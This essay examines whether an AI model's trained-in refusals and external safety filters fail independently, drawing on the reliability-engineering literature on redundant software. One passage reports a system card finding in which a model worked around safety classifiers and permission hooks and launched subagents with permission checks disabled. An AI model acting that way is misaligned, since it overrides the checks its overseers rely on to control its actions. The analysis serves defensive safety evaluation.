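# When External Filters and Trained-In Constraints Fail Together

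## The two layers and the claim that they are independent

Companies that offer large language models to the public, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually defend them against misuse in two ways. The first is a trained-in constraint, a disposition the model learns in training to refuse or avoid something. The second is an external filter ("filter" for short), any check separate from the model that can block its input, output or action.

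If a model wrongly answers one harmful request in ten and the filter misses one in ten, together they should let through one in a hundred, provided they fail independently. This means that a request that gets past the model is no more likely than any other harmful request to get past the filter. Whether this holds is an empirical question about particular models and filters. Reliability engineers have been studying the same question in redundant systems for about forty years.

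### One request and one action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. An input filter checks the request first. If it flags the text, the system ends the exchange or hands the request to a weaker model. Otherwise the request reaches the main model, whose training should lead it to decline. If the model writes the program anyway, an output filter checks the answer and can withhold it. A miss occurs when a layer lets a harmful case through. The user gets the ransomware only if there is a joint miss, in which every layer lets the same case through.

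Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software, need a check at a different point because their actions cause the harm. Say a company asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent decides to delete a folder that holds the only backup of a customer database. Before the command runs, the surrounding software passes it to a gate, which can allow it, block it or ask a person. The two layers here are the model's training, which should have made it reluctant to destroy data without permission, and the gate, which should stop the command if the training did not.

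An external filter protects only if the agent's actions pass through it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases during internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (checks that run before an agent acts), and very rare cases in which it launched subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Though rare, they illustrate the most direct kind of dependence between the layers, in which a failure of the trained-in constraints also causes the external checks to fail.

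### What each kind of filter reads

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It may read the request, the answer or both, and the choice matters because an answer can look harmless without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate input and output checks with one "exchange" classifier that reads the two together. The change cut successful manual attacks by more than half.

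An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it works through a conversation. The probe needs very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

A rule layer consists of fixed, hand-written patterns, such as a list of commands that an agent may never run or folders it may never touch. It matches characters without using a model's judgment, so it cannot take an action's purpose into account. An LLM judge, by contrast, is a general-purpose language model prompted to approve or block an agent's proposed action. The prompt's designer chooses what information to give it, which includes the command and perhaps the user's instructions and the steps that led up to the command.

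Two filters in sequence count as one layer of defense if the second checks only what the first flags. Fable 5.1's defense against cyberattacks works this way, as Anthropic describes it. A probe screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a separate language-model classifier, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block. A harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If the system blocked only requests that both stages flagged, and each stage independently missed one harmful request in ten, nineteen in a hundred would get through, nearly double the miss rate of either stage alone. The arrangement is meant to save money and avoid blocking harmless users, and it works because the developer can set the probe to flag generously.

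### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text has no settled habit of refusing anything. Developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then train it further using feedback. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, outline the two common forms of feedback training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and further training shifts the first model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the people consistently prefer harmless behavior, harmful answers become less probable. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI supplements or replaces the human judges, using a written set of principles called a "constitution". Both forms rest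 on assumptions. The human version, for example, depends on raters who recognize good behavior and a reward model that represents their preferences accurately.

Training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the strength of that tendency varies with the request. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production filters on harmful requests in seven languages and sixteen policy areas, and found that 94.67% of the responses did not facilitate the harm. On the company's chat site, where a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) adds safety guidance, the figure rose to 99.53%. In many of the failures, the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted these responses as failures even when they discouraged the activity.

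### Misses and false alarms

A layer can also raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless case. Blocking more reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and Anthropic moved back and forth along this trade-off with Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. The company tuned its filters cautiously for the June launch, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught most requests related to biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. The model then went offline and came back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique that had prompted US export controls. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.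 By August, Anthropic had cut blocks in biology by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

False alarms matter to the case for layering because they accumulate. If either of two layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks one harmless request in a hundred, together they block close to two in a hundred unless their errors overlap. A developer who adds a layer can therefore expect more false alarms. How much safety the layer adds depends on how many harmful requests it catches that the existing layer misses.

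### The Swiss cheese picture

The usual image for layered defense comes from the psychologist James Reason. Each protection is a slice of Swiss cheese, its holes are the conditions under which it fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. With enough slices, this becomes unlikely, even though every slice has holes. Engineers call the strategy defense in depth. Nuclear plants rely on it, using surveillance and emergency measures to back up the ordinary reliability of their equipment.

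Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. In the most favorable case, the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail at once, so the risk is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, nine of the ten add no protection, and the risk is one in ten, which is ten times the risk with the single technique.

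For two layers that each miss one case in ten, the joint miss rate can therefore lie anywhere from zero, when their misses never coincide, to one in ten, when they always do. The familiar figure of one in a hundred is correct only if the misses are independent. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation coefficient, φ, which is zero in that case and positive when the layers miss together more often than they would by chance. In the picture, the overlap depends on where the holes are, which can't be worked out from their number and size in each slice.

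### Who claims what

The claim that a system's layers fail independently is much stronger than the claim that it has several layers. The large developers openly make the weaker claim. Anthropic says it applies "layered safeguards" to the model in production, and that they help offset some weaker results in long conversations. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list sandboxing (confining a program to a closed environment), review of code changes and blocking classifiers among the measures that can stop a model inside the company. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI names defense in depth as a core principle in its post *How we think about safety and alignment*, and that Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its technical approach to safety appeals to the same idea in discussing misuse.

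No company claims in these statements that the two layers are independent. Anthropic comes closest when it calls its probes and external classifiers "complementary", since each appears to catch things that the other cannot. This is useful evidence that they miss different things. But it compares one filter with another, not with the model's own refusals, and two filters can complement each other on many cases while both persistently miss some others.

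People tend to assume independence only when they multiply the two layers' miss rates to get a single rate for the system. Dung and Mai at least state the assumption explicitly, and they think it probably fails. They compared seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis is theoretical and covers ways of building or training a safe model but not monitoring, so it doesn't show how a trained-in constraint and a filter behave together.

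### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, make the boundary between the layers unusually easy to see. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz also gives Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. Any refusals trained into one model are therefore also present in the other.

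As far as Anthropic's documents show, the safeguards that separate the two are filters. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic defined its classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send queries flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged by the biology safeguards to Opus 5. Something other than Fable's own refusal must flag these queries. If version 5.2 keeps 5.1's design, the probe and classifier already described do so for cybersecurity. A user whose query is flagged still gets an answer, but from a less capable model with its own trained-in constraints.

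Tests with the filters off show that one layer can provide nearly all the protection. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on a test of writing working exploits, code that turns a software flaw into control of a program, against a stripped-down version of the Firefox browser. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. With the filters on, the classifiers fired consistently across all the cybersecurity tests, and Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older model that takes over when they fire. Defenders write exploits too, so Anthropic may not want the model itself to refuse this work. But the trained-in constraint stopped almost nothing on these tasks, so multiplying the two layers' failure rates would give roughly the filter's failure rate alone.

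### The requests that count

A filter adds protection only on harmful requests that the model would answer without it. If the model would have refused anyway, a correct block changes little and a miss does no harm. The joint miss rate is therefore the share of harmful requests that the model would answer without the filter, multiplied by the share *of those requests* that the filter misses. Using the filter's average miss rate over all harmful requests instead gives the same result only if the two layers fail independently.

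The difference can reverse a ranking. Take 1,000 harmful requests, of which the model on its own would answer 100, and two invented filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, out of all 1,000 harmful requests | 900 | 800 |
| Blocked, out of the 100 answered requests | 50 | 95 |
| Joint misses | 50 | 5 |

Filter A is more accurate than the other filter on harmful requests overall, so a buyer comparing average scores would choose it. However, ten times as many harmful requests get past both Filter A and the model, because half of the filter's errors fall on the tenth of requests where the model also fails.

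Published figures differ in which of these quantities they describe. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic reports the share of all harmful examples that it flagged, and the filter got the highest score the test could register. The 94.67% for the model's own behavior comes from a different set of requests, so the two figures can't be combined into a joint rate. An earlier result is more useful here. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) from 86% on the unguarded model to 4.4%. The 86% were attacks that had already beaten the model's training, so comparing the two rates gives some indication of how the classifiers handle requests the model would answer. They stopped about 95% of them. A filter could also stop 95% of the requests in a test made up of blunt requests that any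 current model declines, but the model would have refused those without the filter.

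## How separately built defenses come to fail together

Two layers' miss rates are not enough to work out how often the layers fail together. Suppose a developer tests both on the same harmful cases, and layer 1 misses a share p₁ of them while layer 2 misses a share p₂. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ is the error correlation. The term p₁p₂ is the product that people use when they assume independence, and the rest corrects for overlap. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. Score each case 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance between the two sets of scores is the true joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives φ. The formula is this definition rearranged, so it holds for any pair of layers, whatever makes them fail.

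For two layers that each miss one case in ten, the square root comes to 0.09, and the joint miss rate depends on φ as follows:

| φ | Joint miss rate | Chance that layer 2 misses a case that layer 1 missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.046 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% |

At φ = 0.4, nearly five times as many harmful cases get through as independence predicts, although neither layer's own score has changed.

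The right-hand column shows another way to calculate the joint miss rate, which is to multiply p₁ by the chance that layer 2 misses what layer 1 missed. The earlier comparison of Filters A and B used this form, which doesn't require φ.

Two layers can't jointly miss more cases than either misses alone, so the joint miss rate is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. This also limits φ, which can reach 1 only if the layers miss exactly the same cases and so have equal miss rates. Suppose layer 1 misses 10% of cases and layer 2 misses 1%. In the worst case, layer 1 misses everything that layer 2 misses and so adds no protection, yet φ is only about 0.30. Because a correlation that looks mild can mean that one layer misses everything the other does, φ needs to be read alongside the miss rates.

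Correlation also matters more as layers improve. If two layers each miss one case in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will miss the same case about once in a million. With φ at only 0.1, the rate is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

It is natural to expect a φ of zero from layers that different people built without consulting each other. In the late 1970s, when Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, software engineers likewise hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. Engineers already protected hardware with spare parts, which tend to wear out at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same bugs. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write their own programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority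 answer.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why developing programs separately does not make their failures independent. They considered all the programmers who might write a given program and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose versions would fail on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. If a developer trained a guard model from scratch many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, the difficulty of a harmful request would be the share of the resulting models that missed it.

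Eckhardt and Lee were also exact about what "independently developed" means: someone draws the versions at random from the population, and the choice of one has no influence on the choice of another. For a particular input x, two such versions both fail with probability θ(x)², just as independence would have it. But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the rate at which both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs:

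E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical single version. Multiplying the failure rates of two such versions gives its square. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is zero if all inputs that can occur are equally hard, and positive otherwise. So whenever difficulty varies, two versions that share only the problem they solve fail together more often than independence predicts.

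Suppose two layers come from the same process, and each has a 1% chance of missing any given case in the easier 90% and a 50% chance in the hardest 10%. Each layer alone misses 5.9% of all cases, so if their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss the same case 0.35% of the time. The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.51%, which is about seven times as high, and almost all of these joint misses are in the hardest 10% of cases.

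This happens because a case that layer 1 misses is probably a hard one. About 85% of a layer's misses fall in the hard tenth, so once layer 1 has missed a case, the chance that layer 2 misses it too rises from 5.9% to about 43%. The corresponding φ is 0.39. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates Hughes's parallel model for hardware with two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too.

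Even reliable layers can fail together. Eckhardt and Lee warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence, because independence depends on how much inputs vary in difficulty. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and even the hardest cause only one program in ten to fail, so an average program fails twice in ten thousand runs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but the variation in difficulty raises the number needed to seventeen.

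Either a model or its filter can stop a harmful request on its own, much as either of two channels in a nuclear reactor's protection system can order a shutdown. Such a system fails only if both channels fail. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a small example of this kind, in which programs fail only within the same 1% of demands. A single program fails on 0.58% of all demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of demands, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Adding a second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

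Adding another layer that can block can't let more harmful cases through, provided it leaves the other layers unchanged. At worst, it catches nothing the others missed and causes false alarms. Majority voting lacks this guarantee, because adding voters makes a wrong result more likely on inputs where more than half of the possible voters would fail.

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to AI defenses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) draws on it for gates that check agents' actions. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) finds that the φ of the most strongly correlated pair of safeguards is only 0.026 above what difficulty alone predicts.

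### Different processes with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to versions that come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that come from two, because a project can require its teams to use, say, different programming languages or different ways of testing. Process A then has its own difficulty function, θA, and process B has θB. For any given input, the versions still fail independently, with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

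E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The variance has become a covariance, which is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. But it can also be zero, or even negative if A's hard cases tend to be easy for B.

Take the two layers from the earlier example and leave everything about them unchanged, except that layer B's hard cases are now a different tenth:

| Share of cases | Chance that A misses | Chance that B misses | Contribution to the joint miss rate |
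|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00008 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

Each layer alone still misses 5.9% of cases, but only 0.11% of cases get past both. This joint miss rate is less than a twentieth of what it was when the layers' hard cases coincided, and less than a third of what would be expected if their misses were independent. Tests that score each layer separately could not distinguish the two situations.

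The algebra also gives a general reason to mix processes. Since (θA − θB)² can't be negative, the joint miss rate of a mixed pair, which is the average of θAθB, is at most the mean of the joint miss rates for two A layers and two B layers. If two A layers would do as well as two B layers, a mixed pair does at least as well as either, and it does better unless the two difficulty functions are identical. Littlewood therefore treats the single-process result as the worst case.

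The condition about doing equally well matters because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, a very different process may produce versions so unreliable that a second version of the better kind would have been the wiser choice. In the example above, suppose a third kind of layer misses 60% of all cases, evenly, so its misses are uncorrelated with A's. Paired with A, it gives a joint miss rate of 0.6 × 0.059, or 0.035. A second layer of type A, with its φ of 0.39, gives 0.025. A developer who chose layers only for low error correlation would pick the third kind, despite its higher joint miss rate.

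Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations using data from two experiments and found one positive and one negative. Researchers had planted errors on purpose in the experiment that gave the negative value, and the 2001 review calls that case rather contrived.

A model's refusals and an external filter usually come from different processes, so Littlewood and Miller's version fits them better. That version does not fix the sign of the extra term. To determine the sign, a developer has to find out whether the requests that get past the model's training are also hard for the filter.

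Both theories describe averages over all the versions a process might have produced, but a company deploys one model with one filter. Littlewood and colleagues therefore also consider two known versions, each of which either passes or fails on every input. The joint failure rate is again a product plus a covariance, this time between two lists of ones and zeros, which is the formula at the start of this section. A particular pair can do much better or worse than the average. Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions with no failures in common would not refute their theorem, just as two heads in two tosses don't show that a coin is biased. The theory gives a reason to expect a positive φ, but φ has to be measured for each system.

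### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students in senior and graduate classes to write the same program, and received nine versions from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, read up to 100 radar points, checked fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results.

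The students could consult any book but not each other. An earlier experiment with the same problem had revealed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it out. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the study. Every program got a different set of tests, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them and made the accepted programs look more independent than they were.

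All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the gold program's or if the program crashed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Of the 27, six never failed and another 17 got more than 99.9% of the tests right. The worst failed 9,656 times, a little under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Usually two, three or four failed, but on two of the tests eight did.

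Even programs that fail independently will sometimes fail on the same test by chance. From each program's own failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability that no program would fail on a given test and the probability that exactly one would, assuming independence. They subtracted both from one to get the probability of two or more failures. Under that assumption, the number of coincident failures over a million tests follows a binomial distribution, which at this size is very close to a normal curve. The observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Working backward from that result gives an expected count of about 126, so coincident failures were roughly ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

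In one pair, version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that made version 8, from Virginia, fail. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about 0.3 times on average in the whole million inputs. A system that failed only when both programs did would have been exactly as reliable as version 8 alone. The pair's φ is only 0.59 because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs, but that is the highest φ possible for two programs with these failure counts. Other pairs never failed together.

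In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a misconception passed on by one teacher doesn't explain them either.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. To test whether three points lie on a line, some programmers checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs that also made the first program fail. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the computer's limited precision makes them differ in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight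 times. So programs can share a mistake and still mostly fail on different inputs.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to their causes and also found that some apparently different logical errors led to correlated failures. They attributed this to special cases in the input that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. Two AI layers may likewise have weaknesses that look unrelated but let the same requests through, so listing each layer's known weaknesses can't establish how far their misses overlap.

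Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, and did not conclude that redundancy fails. In figures they gave later, a single program failed on average in 0.0007 of the tests, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on average in 0.00004, so voting cut failures by a factor of more than ten. Littlewood and colleagues stress that this is an average, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

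### The dispute over the experiment

The result drew years of criticism, mostly from Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections one at a time and answered them, sometimes heatedly, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly argued that the students' "casual programming process" was not real N-version programming, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's own published method, that the students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, and that the students' programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported a failure rate.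 They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. This makes some sense, since testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

The critics also said that their own experiments had produced different results. In a flight-control study at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But a count of identical faults doesn't show whether the programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had ever tested for that. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification had dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

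Joseph also objected that if three programs fail on the same input in three different ways, the system has not failed, because no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails when it needs an answer and produces none. The objection is weaker for a pair of safety layers, because a layer can miss a harmful case in only one way, by letting it through.

The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) notes that later studies with human programmers had much lower error rates and suggests that the use of students explains the difference. But a lower failure rate for each program doesn't by itself mean that the programs' failures overlap less. Knight and Leveson mention that the faults of one participant with more than ten years of professional experience correlated with those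 of a student across the country who had none.

Later evidence settles most of the dispute. NASA had four universities produce 20 programs for a different problem, using a method close to the one the critics preferred, and a team that included Kelly also rejected independence. Bishop (1995) reports in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the average group of three in that experiment was only about four times as reliable as a single program. The critics did have a point about method, though. In a flight-control experiment that Lyu and a colleague published in 1993, with stricter procedures and much more testing, no fault appeared in more than two of twelve programs, and the average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as a single program. Better development reduced the number of shared faults, and so the harm that dependence could do, but it did not make independence a safe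 assumption.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, underlying model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio is nearly four, down from ten in 1986, but the excess is 29 standard deviations, too large to be chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which all the versions had in common.

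Redundancy still helped a great deal. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. That last figure may be a poor guide to AI defenses, because it depends on many of the programs being nearly perfect. A group with at least two faultless programs always has a correct majority, however strongly the other programs' failures correlate.

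One specification might still be unusual, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if each program's failures fell at random among the tests. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict.

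Their comparison treats all tests as equally hard, an assumption Eckhardt and Lee warned against in their theory. Nogueira and colleagues recognized the problem and analyzed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but difficulty can still vary within each group. Their result therefore shows that the programs fail together, but not that the models share a particular flaw. The loss to someone relying on the vote is the same either way. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 0.43 and 0.44 of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. With five programs, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

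### How unrelated faults surface together

Bishop measures overlap with a dependency factor, D, which is the actual joint failure rate divided by the rate that independence predicts:

D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

D is 1 when failures are independent. In the examples above, it is about 7 for the two layers with the same hard cases and about 0.3 for the two with different ones. Its maximum is one divided by the larger of the two failure rates, so it can be very large when failures are rare. For Knight and Leveson's versions 8 and 20, D is over a thousand. D is easier to interpret than φ for someone who has already multiplied two miss rates, because it is the factor by which their product is wrong.

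Bishop and his colleagues used D to study individual faults. In an earlier project, teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a program for a simple reactor protection system. The researchers modified these programs so that they could switch each known fault on or off, and measured how often each pair of faults caused both programs to fail. D ranged from far below 1 to far above it.

The very low values came from pairs in which one program's fault always produced a 1 instead of a 0 and the other's always produced a 0 instead of a 1, so the two programs were never wrong on the same input. Most of the high values came from known problems in the requirements, which had misled more than one team. But some groups of fault pairs had high and nearly equal values of D, although the faults involved different data and had little or nothing in common.

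The cause turned out to be what Bishop calls error masking. The programs combined several conditions with a logical OR, which outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1. If a fault turns one input from 0 to 1, the output is wrong only when all the other inputs are 0, because otherwise it would have been 1 anyway. Both programs receive the same data, so their faults show up at the same time.

If the correct output is 0 on 5% of inputs, and on those inputs each of two programs has an unrelated fault that gives a wrong 1 one time in ten, then each program visibly fails on 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of all inputs. Both fail on 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail on only 0.0025% of inputs. The actual rate is 20 times that, so D is 20, which is one divided by the 5%. Rarer faults would give the same D because their frequency cancels out. This is why Bishop's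 unrelated pairs had such similar values.

The tenfold excess of coincident failures in the 1986 experiment may also be partly due to masking in the problem it used, a possibility its original critics seem to have overlooked. The launch program's specification contains many OR operations. Bishop's analysis indicates that these could produce dependency factors of ten to a hundred, and he suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case for masking. However, the programs in NASA's later experiment also failed together, even though they mostly did arithmetic, which leaves little scope for masking. Many of their shared failures came from nearly identical faults. Two other faults were dissimilar, but both were in the part of the program that detects broken sensors, and both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed.

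Layers of AI defense could behave much like OR gates, although no one designs a language model's refusals that way. Suppose a coding agent's training makes it hesitate over a command if any of several warning signs is present, such as a production server, a missing backup or an instruction from an unknown person, and a separate gate checks for much the same signs. Each layer sometimes misses a sign, but for different reasons. The agent might lose track of details in long conversations, while the gate might misread unusual folder names. Most dangerous commands show several signs at once, so a layer that misses one still reacts to another, and both layers do well in tests. But when a missing backup is the only sign, neither layer has another to fall back on, so both are at their weakest on the same command even though they miss signs for unrelated reasons.

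## Shared rules, training data and model ancestry

In the backup example, the agent and its gate fail on the same command for unrelated reasons. Two layers can also fail together because of a single fact about how people built them, which engineers call a common cause. Both may have learned from the same incomplete policy or the same mislabeled examples, or they may descend from the same model. Common causes fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory because they are one reason the same cases are hard for both layers.

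### Harms that the policy leaves out

A developer has to decide what counts as harmful before training a model to avoid it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how one written policy, with nine categories ranging from violence to copyright violations, shaped a family of guard models. Alibaba's Qwen Team divided the categories into narrower topics, collected sample requests for each and had language models write more like them. It also used the policy to keep the labels consistent. A harm that fits none of the topics gets no sample requests, so the guard can recognize it only if it resembles a harm the topics cover. A broad category for "unethical acts" makes a complete omission less likely, but the team still had to think of the examples.

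Suppose a company's policy forbids helping people stalk strangers but doesn't mention secretly tracking a spouse's phone. The people who rate the model's answers follow the policy and reward helpful replies to such requests, so the model learns to give them. The people who label the filter's training data follow the same policy and mark these requests as safe, so the filter misses them too. The company may not notice, because the requests are also labeled harmless in its test set, which is based on the same policy.

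Even a small gap in the shared policy can account for most joint misses. Suppose one harmful request in a hundred falls into the gap, where both layers always fail, and each layer independently misses one in a hundred of the rest. A test that leaves out the gap would measure a joint miss rate of one in ten thousand. The true rate is just over one in a hundred, and improving either layer on the requests the policy covers can't bring it below one in a hundred.

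Some filters let unlisted harms through by design. The first Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, reads the policy's categories as part of its prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes how the developers sometimes deleted the categories that a training example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". This taught the guard to judge only by the categories in its prompt, so a customer can add a category without retraining. But if the customer forgets a category, the guard has been trained to label content that falls under it "safe".

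Redundant software has the same weakness. Bishop reviews an experiment at KFK, a nuclear research center in Karlsruhe, in which programmers wrote three reactor-shutdown programs from one specification. The researchers found 104 faults, 12 of them from the specification. Acceptance testing removed about nine-tenths of the other faults but only two of these 12, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification. The specification was mostly incomplete or ambiguous where it was at fault, which led programmers to make the same wrong choices. In ten cases, two of the three programs shared a fault.

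English, Norwegian and Finnish teams wrote reactor programs for a project called PODS, and Bishop later used these programs to study masking. The teams were experienced and had good quality control. When the researchers ran the finished programs against each other, they found no design faults, only faults caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Two of these faults appeared in two programs and five in only one, because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently. Poor wording in a safety policy may likewise mislead only one layer if different people interpret the policy for each. A company loses this protection if it settles on one interpretation and uses the resulting labels for both layers.

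A later comparison of programs from the project found that versions the researchers had considered perfect shared a fault, which an incorrect acceptance test had caused. A safety benchmark whose labels repeat the policy's mistakes would be a similar common cause. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on diverse software can produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

The comparison with software is limited because a program has no concept of harm beyond what its programmers wrote, while a language model learns much about harm from ordinary text. The model may refuse to help track a spouse's phone even if the policy never mentions doing so. A policy that wrongly calls something acceptable could do more damage than one that omits it, since training would then reduce any caution both layers already had about it.

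Safety policies differ between developers. The Qwen Team says that guard models and safety datasets follow conflicting policies, which makes labels inconsistent and comparisons unreliable. These differences partly help someone pairing two layers, because one policy may cover a harm that the other omits.

### What guard models learn from

Training data can contain mistakes that are not in the policy. If labelers mark a harmful request as safe, every layer that learns from the label may learn to allow similar requests. If the data contains few examples in some language or subject, every layer that relies on it gets little training in that area.

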